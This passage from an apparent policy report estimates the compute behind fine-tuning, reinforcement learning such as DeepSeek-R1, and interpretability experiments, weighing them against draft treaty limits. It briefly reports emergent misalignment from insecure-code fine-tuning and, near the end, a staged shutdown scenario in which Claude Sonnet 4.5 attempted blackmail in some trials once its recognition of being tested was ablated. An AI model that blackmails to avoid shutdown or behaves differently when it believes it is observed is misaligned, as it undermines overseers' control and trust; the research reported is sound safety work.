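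The correlation is weaker evidence than it looks, because it explains 45 per cent of the variation and comes mainly from a few models above 200 billion parameters. One model with 20 billion parameters became slightly better aligned. The base version of DeepSeek-V3.1 showed only about half the effect of the finished version, which is the same size, so post-training seems to matter too. The ranking of models by size also depends on whether one counts all their parameters or only those used on each token. DeepSeek-V3.1 uses only 37 billion on each token, hardly more than a 32-billion-parameter dense model, which uses all its parameters on every token.

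These results suggest that small models are good enough to find out whether the effect exists and to test explanations of it, if researchers choose suitable training data. They are much less useful for predicting how badly a frontier model would behave. A laboratory that tested only an 8-billion-parameter model on insecure code might conclude there was nothing to worry about.

Researchers still use large models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports insecure-code experiments on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two open-weight models with 235 and 397 billion parameters. Chan and colleagues worry about dangerous uses of fine-tuning, but they consider being able to fine-tune downloadable models crucial for independent research on how AI systems work and how to make them safer.

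Small models can also have a lot of inherited compute. Training a model with half a billion parameters on the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used for Qwen2.5 would take about 5.4 × 10^22 FLOP. A rule that capped the sum of inherited and new compute at 10^22 FLOP would forbid the experiment even on a model of that size.

### How pretraining multiplies fine-tuning data

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, made an early attempt to measure what a fine-tuned model gains from pretraining. At OpenAI, they trained some models from scratch on code in the programming language Python. They pretrained others on ordinary text and then fine-tuned them on the same code. For each fine-tuned model, they worked out how much more Python a fresh model of the same size would have needed to predict code equally well. They called this extra amount the effective data transferred,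 D_T. When fine-tuning data was scarce, it followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × (D_F)^α × N^β

D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters, and N is the number of parameters, leaving out those that only encode words and their positions. For the move from text to Python, the fitted values were k = 19,000, α = 0.18 and β = 0.38. Dividing by D_F shows how many times pretraining multiplies the fine-tuning data:

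D_T ÷ D_F = k × N^β ÷ (D_F)^(1 − α)

In one of their examples, a model with 40 million parameters learned from 300,000 characters of Python and performed as if it had seen about a thousand times as many. The fitted formula gives a multiplier closer to 500, so it is only a rough guide to a single case. The multiplier would fall by a factor of about 6.6 with ten times as much Python, and rise by a factor of about 2.4 with ten times as many parameters. For this pair of subjects, a tenfold increase in model size raised the effective amount of data about as much as a hundredfold increase in fine-tuning data.

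The formula helps explain why new compute predicts the results of small experiments so poorly. Pretraining multiplies the effective size of a dataset most when the dataset is small, and training on a small dataset also takes little compute. Hernandez and colleagues found that when data was limited, fine-tuning used compute more efficiently than training from scratch, not counting the compute used for pretraining. A legal ceiling on new compute would also leave out pretraining compute.

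When Hernandez and colleagues trained on plenty of Python, their smallest pretrained models did worse than models trained from scratch, as if pretraining had left the weights hard to change. They tested only Python and did not study reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on questions paired with answers, so their formula cannot predict the scores of s1.

Three years later, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, tested models of 1 to 16 billion parameters on translation and summarisation. They fitted the error after fine-tuning, L, with a joint law:

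L = A ÷ (X^α × D_F^β) + E

Here D_F is again the amount of fine-tuning data, and X can be the model's size, the amount of pretraining data or the size of the adapter. A, E and the exponents are constants fitted to each task, and E is the error that remains however large X and D_F become. Because the X and D_F terms are multiplied, doubling the fine-tuning data cuts the error above E by the same proportion in a small model as in a large one.

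Zhang and colleagues found that a larger model usually helped more than extra pretraining data, while a larger adapter hardly helped. When they trained adapters, the results depended more on the base model than on the number of examples. But they fitted their scaling law on only a few model sizes, and it predicted the 16-billion-parameter model's results poorly in some tests. They also warned that pretraining data might matter more for open-ended tasks than it did for translation.

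### What newer studies add

Work from 2025 and 2026 covers larger models and a wider range of tasks. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026) fine-tuned models on four sets of customer data at Baseten, a company that sells AI infrastructure. In every set, the lowest error achieved fell steadily as the dense models grew from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, even though each model saw the same 5,000 examples. The trend broadly continued in mixture-of-experts models with up to 235 billion parameters. Adapters achieved about 98 per cent of the improvement from training all the weights, so a developer with limited memory loses little by using them.

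They also compared dense models with mixture-of-experts models. After fine-tuning, three mixture-of-experts models each performed about as well as a dense model whose size was the geometric mean of its active and total parameter counts. By that rule, DeepSeek-V3 would resemble a dense model with about 158 billion parameters, which is far from both its active and its total count. The rule rests on three models from one family, but it suggests that neither count alone indicates how well a mixture-of-experts model will perform after fine-tuning.

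Collecting more examples still helps. When O'Neill and colleagues tripled the number of fresh examples for models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters, the error fell every time, though how much it fell depended mostly on the dataset. Repeating the same examples was less useful. Beyond about two passes, the models answered no better and became worse at following general instructions. Repetition seems to be more useful for reasoning traces. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that, for a fixed number of training steps, models of 7 and 8 billion parameters did better on AIME and GPQA when they saw fewer examples more often. This is consistent with the s1 recipe of a thousand examples and five passes.

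The kind of example matters as well as the number. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (2025) trained twelve base models on many datasets and found larger gains from text to which the base model already assigned high probability. This agrees with Muennighoff and colleagues' explanation for s1, which is that pretraining had exposed the model to a great deal of reasoning and the thousand examples merely activated an existing ability. If they are right, almost all the compute used to build that ability is in the inherited total, but nobody has shown how much of the gain came from activation and how much from new learning.

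Zhang and colleagues found that model size usually mattered more for fine-tuning than the amount of pretraining data, whereas *Scaling Laws for Data-Efficient Visual Transfer Learning* (2025) reports the opposite for image models. This complicates a rule that counts inherited compute, because a developer can reach the same total with a large model trained on little data or a small model trained on much more, and the two checkpoints may not be equally useful to someone fine-tuning on a thousand examples.

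## Reinforcement learning on an existing model: DeepSeek-R1

The thousand examples used to train s1 came from a stronger model. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a stronger model, because the model being trained generates its own attempts and the developer only needs a way to check them. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an experimental model whose only post-training was reinforcement learning. Both started from the pretrained base of DeepSeek-V3. It is hard to tell whether their training would exceed the draft treaty's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, because some estimates of the compute are above the limit and others are well below it.

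### How R1-Zero learned

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the method. The company collected questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic whose answers a computer could check. A mathematical answer had to match the known solution, and a program had to pass a set of tests. The model also earned a reward for keeping its reasoning and its final answer in separate marked sections. DeepSeek avoided a second neural network as the judge, because a model trained for a long time tends to find answers that score higher with such a judge without being any better.

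At each training step the model received 32 questions and wrote 16 answers to each. The algorithm, called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares every answer with the other answers to the same question. If answer i earns the reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and get a reward of 1, while the other 12 get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less so. To keep training stable, the algorithm limits the effect of any single update and penalises the model for drifting away from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

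When all sixteen answers in a group are wrong, they get the same accuracy reward, so the group gives no information about how to solve the problem. About 15 per cent of groups will contain a right answer if the base model solves the problem once in a hundred attempts, but fewer than 2 per cent will if it solves it once in a thousand. *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an early analysis by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, gives this as the reason reinforcement learning works much better on a base model that is already strong.

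Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's average score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7 per cent. The model's answers grew longer throughout training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Both the score and the length jumped at about step 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens.

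R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to the base model and fine-tuned it on a few thousand more readable examples before starting reinforcement learning. It then used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 reasoning samples, added 200,000 non-reasoning samples, fine-tuned on the whole set, and finished with a second round of reinforcement learning. At the average sample length DeepSeek reports, about 5,400 tokens, fine-tuning for two or three passes over the 800,000 samples took between 2 and 3 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the treaty's monitoring threshold.

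### From chip-hours to FLOP

DeepSeek disclosed the cost in September 2025, in the supplement to the *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025).

| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
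| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

The $294,000 total for DeepSeek-R1 covers only new compute. It excludes the pretraining of DeepSeek-V3, which took eighteen times as many chip-hours, or about $5.3 million at the same price. It also excludes the trials that DeepSeek first ran on a smaller model with 30 billion parameters. CTV News' *China's DeepSeek says its hit AI model cost just US$294,000 to train* compared this partial total with the much larger figures reported for American companies.

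To convert the chip-hours into FLOP, one needs the chip's peak speed and the share of that speed that the training achieved, known as utilisation. An H800 can perform at most 9.89 × 10^14 16-bit operations per second. The calculation is then:

147,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 5.3 × 10^8 chip-seconds

5.3 × 10^8 × 9.89 × 10^14 ≈ 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP at full speed

At 20 per cent utilisation: about 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP

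At 40 per cent utilisation: about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP

On these assumptions, the project used between one and two times the treaty's post-training limit. But 20 to 40 per cent utilization is a range for ordinary training, and much of the time in reinforcement learning goes to generating text, which uses a chip's arithmetic units inefficiently. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 5 to 20 per cent for this stage, which would put the project between 2.6 × 10^22 and 1.0 × 10^23 FLOP, at or below the limit.

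The treaty also applies its limit to each run separately, and the project included several runs. R1-Zero alone used between 0.7 and 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP at 20 to 40 per cent utilisation. Training R1 took 41,000 chip-hours, or at most about 6 × 10^22 FLOP at the same utilisation. R1-Zero's compute does not count towards R1's total, because R1 started from the weights of DeepSeek-V3's base model and used only some example answers from R1-Zero. The limit could therefore have banned R1-Zero, the experiment from which DeepSeek learned the method, but still allowed R1.

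### Why the published estimates differ

Epoch AI made its estimate before DeepSeek had disclosed the size of its training batches. It multiplied the number of steps by the number of answers per step, the average length of an answer, the number of active parameters and the operations needed per parameter:

8,000 × 65,536 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

The 65,536 answers per step were a guess based on DeepSeek's earlier work (1,024 questions with 64 answers each), and Epoch AI called this the biggest uncertainty in the calculation. The real number was 512. With that figure and the full 10,400 steps, the same formula gives

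10,400 × 512 × 4,000 × (37 × 10^9) × 8 ≈ 6 × 10^21 FLOP,

or about a hundredth of the original estimate. The average length is also uncertain, since Epoch AI read it off a graph. An average of 8,000 tokens would double the result to 1.3 × 10^22.

The disclosed chip-hours confirm that the first estimate was too high. Even at full speed in 16-bit arithmetic, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours allow only 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP. The first estimate may still affect policy, however. Scher and colleagues give R1's total training compute as about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which equals the sum of Epoch AI's estimate and the 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP of DeepSeek-V3's pretraining. A drafter who relied on that total would conclude that R1's post-training compute was six times the limit.

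Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) take a third approach in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, putting R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75 per cent of the pretraining compute, which would be about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. The percentage is a ratio of chip-hours, so it holds for FLOP only if the chips ran as efficiently in reinforcement learning as in pretraining.

| Basis of the estimate | What it covers | FLOP |
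|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's guess at the batch size | R1-Zero | 6 × 10^23 |
| Share of pretraining chip-hours | R1-Zero | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Chip-hours at 20 to 40 per cent utilisation | Whole project | 1.0 to 2.1 × 10^23 |
| Chip-hours at 5 to 20 per cent utilisation | Whole project | 0.3 to 1.0 × 10^23 |
| Disclosed batch size, 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per answer | R1-Zero | 0.6 to 1.3 × 10^22 |

The last row implies that R1-Zero's chips ran at 2 to 4 per cent of their peak. That is low but plausible. A model generates text one token at a time, so a chip spends much of its time waiting for data from memory. A few very long answers can hold up a whole batch. DeepSeek's software also moved models in and out of the chips' memory between stages, and running programs against their tests took time, although the company overlapped that work with other tasks.

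How generated tokens are counted adds a smaller difference. Writing a token takes two operations per active parameter, learning from it takes six, and running the reference copy of the model takes another two, for a total of ten. Epoch AI used eight for R1-Zero, allowing for DeepSeek-V3's unusually demanding attention mechanism (the part that relates each token to earlier ones) but assuming that some results of the first pass could be reused. A regulator who counted only the learning would get six.

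Estimates of R1-Zero's training compute range from just under the monitoring threshold to above the ban threshold, depending on how inspectors measure it. The treaty defines its limits in operations, so an estimate from token counts follows the text more closely if the developer's logs are reliable. Chip-hours are easier to verify from outside, but they would overstate the operations used in reinforcement learning by a factor of about ten unless inspectors assumed very low utilisation, so an agency using them would need a separate conversion rate for this kind of training.

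Developers could also reduce the count by changing how they train. A model can write many answers, a program can discard the wrong ones, and the developer can fine-tune on the rest, as DeepSeek did for its 600,000 samples of reasoning. Under the draft's definition, running a model is not training, so only the fine-tuning would count. If the same model writes answers inside a reinforcement-learning loop, generating them is part of a process that optimises its parameters, so it presumably does count. The draft would be easier to apply if it counted the compute used to generate all text for training a model.

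### Smaller and larger runs

Some reinforcement-learning runs are hundreds of times smaller than the treaty's lowest threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale*, published in 2025, estimates the compute for Phi-4-reasoning, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft. Its reinforcement learning lasted 90 steps, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, the run used 460 million tokens and roughly 4 × 10^19 FLOP, less than 0.01 per cent of the pretraining compute. Microsoft had already fine-tuned the model on reasoning traces from OpenAI's o3-mini, so this small run refined an ability that the model had largely learned from those traces.

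Other researchers have reduced the number of training questions or trained weights. Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) used a single training example, and work from 2026 trains only a handful of parameters. Neither change greatly reduces the FLOP. Compute depends on how many tokens the model writes, so 512 attempts at one problem take about as much compute as 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, if the answers are equally long. Freezing almost all the weights saves only two of the ten operations per parameter, because the model still has to write every answer and carry the error signal back through its layers. A limit on dataset size or the number of trained parameters would therefore be a poor substitute for a limit on FLOP. If such experiments succeed, they show how little new information a pretrained model needs.

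Nvidia used 140,000 H100 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train Llama-Nemotron Ultra, a 253-billion-parameter model derived from Llama 3.1 405B. Epoch AI estimates that this took between 1 × 10^23 and 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, with the higher figure assuming 30 per cent utilisation. That is at or above the treaty's ban threshold, but less than 1 per cent of the compute used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Because the estimate is based on chip-hours, it may be too high for the same reason as the larger estimates for R1-Zero.

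Khatri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Meta, used more than 400,000 chip-hours to study how the results of reinforcement learning improve with compute. Their longest run took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips, with a model of only 8 billion parameters. A GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H800 in 16-bit arithmetic, so at 5 to 20 per cent utilisation the run used between 0.5 and 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. They fitted the share of held-out problems that the model solved, R, with a curve that rises and then levels off:

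R − R_0 = (A − R_0) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R_0 is the starting score, C the compute used so far, and A the ceiling that the score approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of their longest run and correctly predicted the rest.

This matters for a research ceiling because it lets a developer learn about an illegal run from a legal one. The researchers tested most choices of method in runs of 16,000 hours or fewer, at or near the treaty's monitoring threshold by the same conversion. Most choices changed only how fast the model improved, but some raised its maximum performance, A. Doing the arithmetic in the model's last layer more precisely raised A from 0.52 to 0.61 with almost no extra compute. However, some methods that looked best in short runs did worse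 in long ones, so a researcher limited to very small experiments might choose the wrong method.

The starting model also made a large difference. When Khatri and colleagues applied their method to Llama 4 Scout, a mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion active parameters, it outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Two developers under the same ceiling on new compute can therefore end up with very different models if they start from different ones.

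Leading companies have quickly increased the compute they use for reinforcement learning, though they publish few figures. OpenAI reported that o3 used ten times the training compute of o1, released four months earlier, and Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to reinforcement learning. Khatri and colleagues describe a similar increase between xAI's Grok-3 and Grok-4. *How well does RL scale* infers another tenfold increase from o3 to GPT-5, because o3 needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5 on two tests. This evidence is indirect, and OpenAI has not confirmed the increase. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that companies were working to raise their spending on this stage from about a million dollars to hundreds of millions or billions. By Epoch AI's conversion, hundreds of millions of dollars would buy more than 10^26 FLOP, a thousand times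 the treaty's limit.

Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used. If it used about as much as R1-Zero's, then o3's would have used somewhere between 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, and GPT-5's perhaps ten times that. The treaty's post-training limit would block runs of this size, though it barely affects a repeat of R1. Epoch AI expected growth in reinforcement learning compute to slow from tenfold every few months to about fourfold a year once it made up a large share of all training compute, probably by 2026.

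This growth weakens an objection to compute limits. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws built around the scale of pretraining would become less effective as companies turned to reasoning methods, which improved models without larger pretraining runs. R1 is a good example of his concern. But if further progress needs reinforcement learning on the scale of pretraining, a FLOP limit can still cover it, provided that the limit includes post-training.

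### Creating ability or drawing it out

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence compares Pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves in a single attempt, with Pass@N, the share it solves at least once in N attempts. For a problem that the model solves with probability p,

Pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

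If the base model solves a problem 30 per cent of the time and training raises this to 90 per cent, Pass@1 improves greatly, but Pass@1024 barely changes because it was already almost 100 per cent. A problem that the base model solves once in a thousand attempts has a Pass@1024 of about 64 per cent. If training makes the model abandon the approach that occasionally worked, Pass@1024 falls to zero while Pass@1 hardly changes.

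Yue and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning improved a model's results on single attempts but worsened them over many attempts. This suggests that training had concentrated the model on methods it already knew and discarded some rarer ones. Liu and colleagues (2025), by contrast, reported that prolonged training increased the range of problems a model could solve. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to explain both results in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained two open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, on 48,000 mathematics problems and gave each model up to 1,024 attempts at a range of tests.

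Their most common result matched that of Yue and colleagues, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, which the base model rarely solved, training raised Qwen's Pass@1 from 3.8 to 9.9 per cent and its Pass@1024 from 34 to 51 per cent. On one set of programming problems, adding programming questions to the mathematics training data reversed the direction of the change in Qwen's Pass@1024.

For each of 240 questions, Cheng and colleagues also compared the methods used in 16 answers from the base model with those used in 16 from the trained model. The trained model used fewer distinct methods per question, an average of 2.66 compared with 3.24. Yet 12.7 per cent of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's answers to the same question. Training may not have introduced those methods, because 16 answers are a small sample. A method that the base model uses 5 per cent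 of the time would be missing from all 16 answers in 44 per cent of cases.

They argue from a mathematical model that training can raise or lower Pass@N simply by changing how often the language model chooses each of its existing strategies, so no new strategy is needed to explain either result. The mathematical model assumes a fixed set of strategies, so it cannot show that new ones never arise. Their experiments also lasted only 200 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero, and therefore provide little evidence about what much longer training can do.

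DeepSeek's own account supports both sides. In the main text of *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, DeepSeek describes how sophisticated reasoning gradually appeared without anyone explicitly teaching it to the model. In the supplement, it acknowledges that pretraining had exposed the base model to a large amount of worked reasoning, and to web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models. According to DeepSeek, this exposure enabled the base model to produce plausible solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out the good ones. On present evidence, drawing out existing ability probably explains most of the gain in short runs, but the effect of very long runs is still uncertain.

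If reinforcement learning mostly draws out ability the base model already has, a count of new compute leaves out most of what produced that ability, as with s1. That is an argument for counting inherited compute or controlling who can obtain the weights. It also means that a ban on further training would not remove the ability from a model that is already public, because someone who can check answers automatically could run the base model a thousand times and keep an answer that worked.

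If reinforcement learning creates ability, the compute used for it deserves more weight, and a limit such as 10^23 FLOP could restrict what developers get from old checkpoints. The compute used to train those checkpoints would still matter, because an algorithm that learns from right answers needs a model that sometimes produces them.

Making an existing ability reliable can be as important as creating one. If errors are independent, a model that gets each step of a task right 90 per cent of the time will complete twenty steps without an error in about 12 per cent of attempts. At 99 per cent per step, it will succeed in about 82 per cent. A regulator worried about tasks with many steps would have reason to restrict this training even if it added no new ability.

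The choice of rule also determines how much the uncertainty about R1's compute matters. If inherited compute counted towards a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the uncertainty would not matter, because DeepSeek-V3 had already exceeded that limit. If only new compute counted, the R1-Zero run could be banned, need a permit, or go unnoticed, depending on which estimate of its compute is right, since the estimates differ by a factor of a hundred.

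## Probing and ablation: experiments that leave the weights unchanged

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning produce new weights, but much research on existing models leaves the weights alone. Researchers run a finished model and record its activations, or change the activations partway through and see what happens to the output. This lets them check whether the model represents something its output does not mention, such as that it is probably being tested.

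### How the experiments work

For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has 7,168 entries in DeepSeek-V3. Every layer reads the list and adds to its values, and the model predicts the next token from the final version. Let h be the list after one of the middle layers.

A linear probe tests whether h contains a particular piece of information. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model distinguishes true statements from false ones. She collects several thousand statements, labels each as true or false, runs them through the model and saves h at the last token of each. She then fits a weight for each entry in h (together called w) and a constant b, so that

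p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

comes out near 1 for true statements and near 0 for false ones. Here w·h means multiplying each entry in h by its weight and adding up the results. Finally, she tests the probe on new statements, preferably about other subjects, in case it has only learned to recognise certain topics or wordings.

A probe that passes this test shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. To find out, the researcher can intervene. For an ablation, she takes a direction v that stands for the concept, such as w scaled to a length of one, and removes the part of h that lies along it:

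h_ablated = h − (h·v)v

The remaining layers then run on the altered list. She compares the output with the outputs of an ordinary run and a run in which she removed a random direction instead.

Steering adds the concept instead of removing it:

h_steered = h + αv

The number α sets the steering strength. In two dimensions, if h were (3, 4) and v were (1, 0), ablation would give (0, 4) and steering with α = 2 would give (5, 4). Researchers often compute v as the average activation for texts about the concept minus the average for other texts. They have to find a suitable α, because weak steering has no visible effect and very strong steering makes the model write nonsense.

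### What they cost

Running 10,000 prompts of 1,000 tokens through a model with 37 billion active parameters takes

2 × (37 × 10^9) × 10^7 ≈ 7.4 × 10^17 FLOP.

Recording the activations for a probe takes as much compute as training an adapter on a thousand examples. DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 4.4 million times as much. Fitting the probe adds almost nothing, because a hundred passes over 10,000 saved activation vectors take about 4 × 10^10 operations, fewer than the model uses to process one token. An ablation or steering experiment takes about twice as much compute as recording alone, because it needs one run with the change and another without it.

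Dictionaries of features are the main exception. A probe detects one concept chosen by the researcher, whereas a sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite any activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large set, the dictionary. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) describes training a sparse autoencoder as expensive. As a rough illustration, a dictionary of a million features for one layer of DeepSeek-V3 would have about 14 billion parameters. Training it on 10 billion tokens would take about 9 × 10^20 FLOP, and running DeepSeek-V3 to produce the activations would take another 7 × 10^20.

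A set of dictionaries for a dozen layers would therefore use slightly more than 10^22 FLOP, the draft treaty's threshold for monitoring. The treaty's limits could apply because training a dictionary optimises parameters, although these are the dictionary's parameters and not the language model's. But each dictionary would probably count as a separate run, well below the threshold.

### Introspection in Claude models

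Language models often describe their own thinking, but they may be making it up. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2025) used steering to test whether such descriptions ever depend on what is happening inside the model. Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, chose fifty words at random and recorded each model's activations just before it answered the request "Tell me about" followed by the word. He then subtracted the average activations for other words to get a direction for each concept.

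He then told the model that researchers might have injected a thought into its activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. While the model processed the question and wrote its answer, he added the concept's direction to the activations of one layer. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then named the concept correctly. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, graded the answers.

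Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, the most capable of the nine released models he tested, succeeded about 20 per cent of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the released models claimed to detect a thought. The injection didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to say yes to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" cannot explain the result.

The 20 per cent figure comes from the best layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model, and the best strength. With fifty concepts, it amounts to about ten successes, so the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 33 per cent. The figure also depends on explaining the experiment to the model beforehand. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested introspection.

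Older Claude models did worse, but among them the more capable models did not consistently do better. Some tended to refuse the task. Versions of Sonnet 3.5, Haiku 3.5 and Opus 3 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals reported injected thoughts more often than they raised false alarms. Models with only pretraining often claimed to detect thoughts that were not there, and showed no net ability to detect injected ones. Some of the difference between old and new models may therefore come from post-training rather than from size or pretraining compute.

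Other researchers have since found the effect in open-weight models. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the injection test on large open-source models, which could detect an anomaly but often could not identify it. Macar and Li Yang, whose work Lindsey helped to supervise, found modest detection rates and no false alarms in open-weight models. The ability was absent before post-training and appeared during a stage that trains the model to favor some answers over others.

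Researchers could therefore have discovered the effect without access to Claude, though not necessarily with a small model. They needed access to Claude to learn that Opus 4 and 4.1 performed best and how often each succeeds. Those results matter to anyone deciding how far to trust a particular model's self-reports.

### The global workspace study

Some neuroscientists think that people become conscious of information when the brain puts it into a "global workspace" that many other processes can access. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for something with the same function in Claude. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

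Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change to h changes the final version of the residual stream, both at the same token and at later ones. They averaged this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of (∂h_final ÷ ∂h)

The model uses a matrix to turn its final list into word scores. Multiplying h by J and then by this matrix ranks the whole vocabulary. The top-ranked words are those that h would, on average, make the model more likely to say now or later.

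The lens needs no training, but it needs one backward pass for each entry in the residual stream on each prompt. For DeepSeek-V3 and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, that would be about 7 million backward passes and 7 × 10^19 FLOP. Neel Nanda, who leads research on the internals of language models at Google DeepMind, points out in his review in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) that ten prompts work almost as well. His team used four prompts to build a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters. This took about an hour on eight Nvidia H200 chips, which could have performed at most about 3 × 10^19 operations in that time.

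In one experiment, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appeared in the lens partway through the model, though it was not in the question or the answer. When they replaced the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across fifty such questions, the swap produced the answer that matched the new word in 54 per cent of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model they tested, and 70 per cent on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

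The swap might instead be changing the answer directly, if the direction for "spider" already contains some of the direction for "8". To test this, Gurnee and colleagues also swapped the answers themselves at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer did, which suggests that the model first identifies the animal, then uses it to find the number.

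They also removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token. Sonnet 4.5 could still classify the mood of a text and answer multiple-choice factual questions, but its accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero when they removed the directions across enough layers. The lens directions account for less than a tenth of the variation in the model's activations, so most of its two-step reasoning seems to depend on a small part of its internal state.

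Another ablation shows why these experiments interest safety researchers. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 trials, and in 71 per cent of them it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. After Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it mentioned a test in 3 per cent of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Nanda thinks there is probably a real effect but considers this evidence less reliable, because the ablation may only stop the model from writing certain words, and what it writes affects what it does next.

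### Whether a smaller model would have been enough

The difference between Haiku's 54 per cent and the larger models' 70 per cent is eight questions out of fifty, which could be chance. Opus did no better than Sonnet. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know whether smaller models have an equally rich workspace, a poorer one or none. Before publication, Nanda and two junior researchers tried to reproduce the findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model which he describes as weaker.

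| Experiment | Claude models | Qwen 3.6 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Swapping an unspoken intermediate concept | Matching answer in 54 to 70 per cent of trials | Weak effect; swapping the answer worked better |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying a text | Worked, generally more often in larger models | Moderate success |
| Finding and swapping English concepts behind answers in other languages | Worked | Worked |
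| Planning a rhyme | Worked | Failed |
| Intermediate steps in mental arithmetic | Worked | Failed |

Nanda concluded that the central claims held up. But the Qwen results on two-step questions could not rule out the simpler explanation, and he suspects that the questions his model could answer were too easy. He attributes the failures on rhyme and arithmetic either to mistakes by his team or to the weaker model. A model that cannot do a calculation without writing out the steps has no internal intermediate steps for the lens to detect, so some of these experiments need a capable model, though not necessarily the most capable one.

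Other parts of the work need much less compute. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed mathematically that the lens favours directions along which small changes grow from layer to layer and have similar effects across tokens and contexts. They tested the theory on a Bayes filter, a standard method for estimating something hidden from noisy observations. The theory explains earlier results from the lens but doesn't settle whether Claude has a global workspace.

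Even the Qwen replication relied on a lot of inherited compute. If Alibaba trained this model on as many tokens as Qwen2.5, its pretraining took about 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A limit of 10^24 FLOP that included inherited compute would forbid the replication as well as the original study.

### Why rules about training miss this work

The draft treaty's compute limits cover only runs that optimise a model's parameters, so even much lower limits would leave these experiments out.

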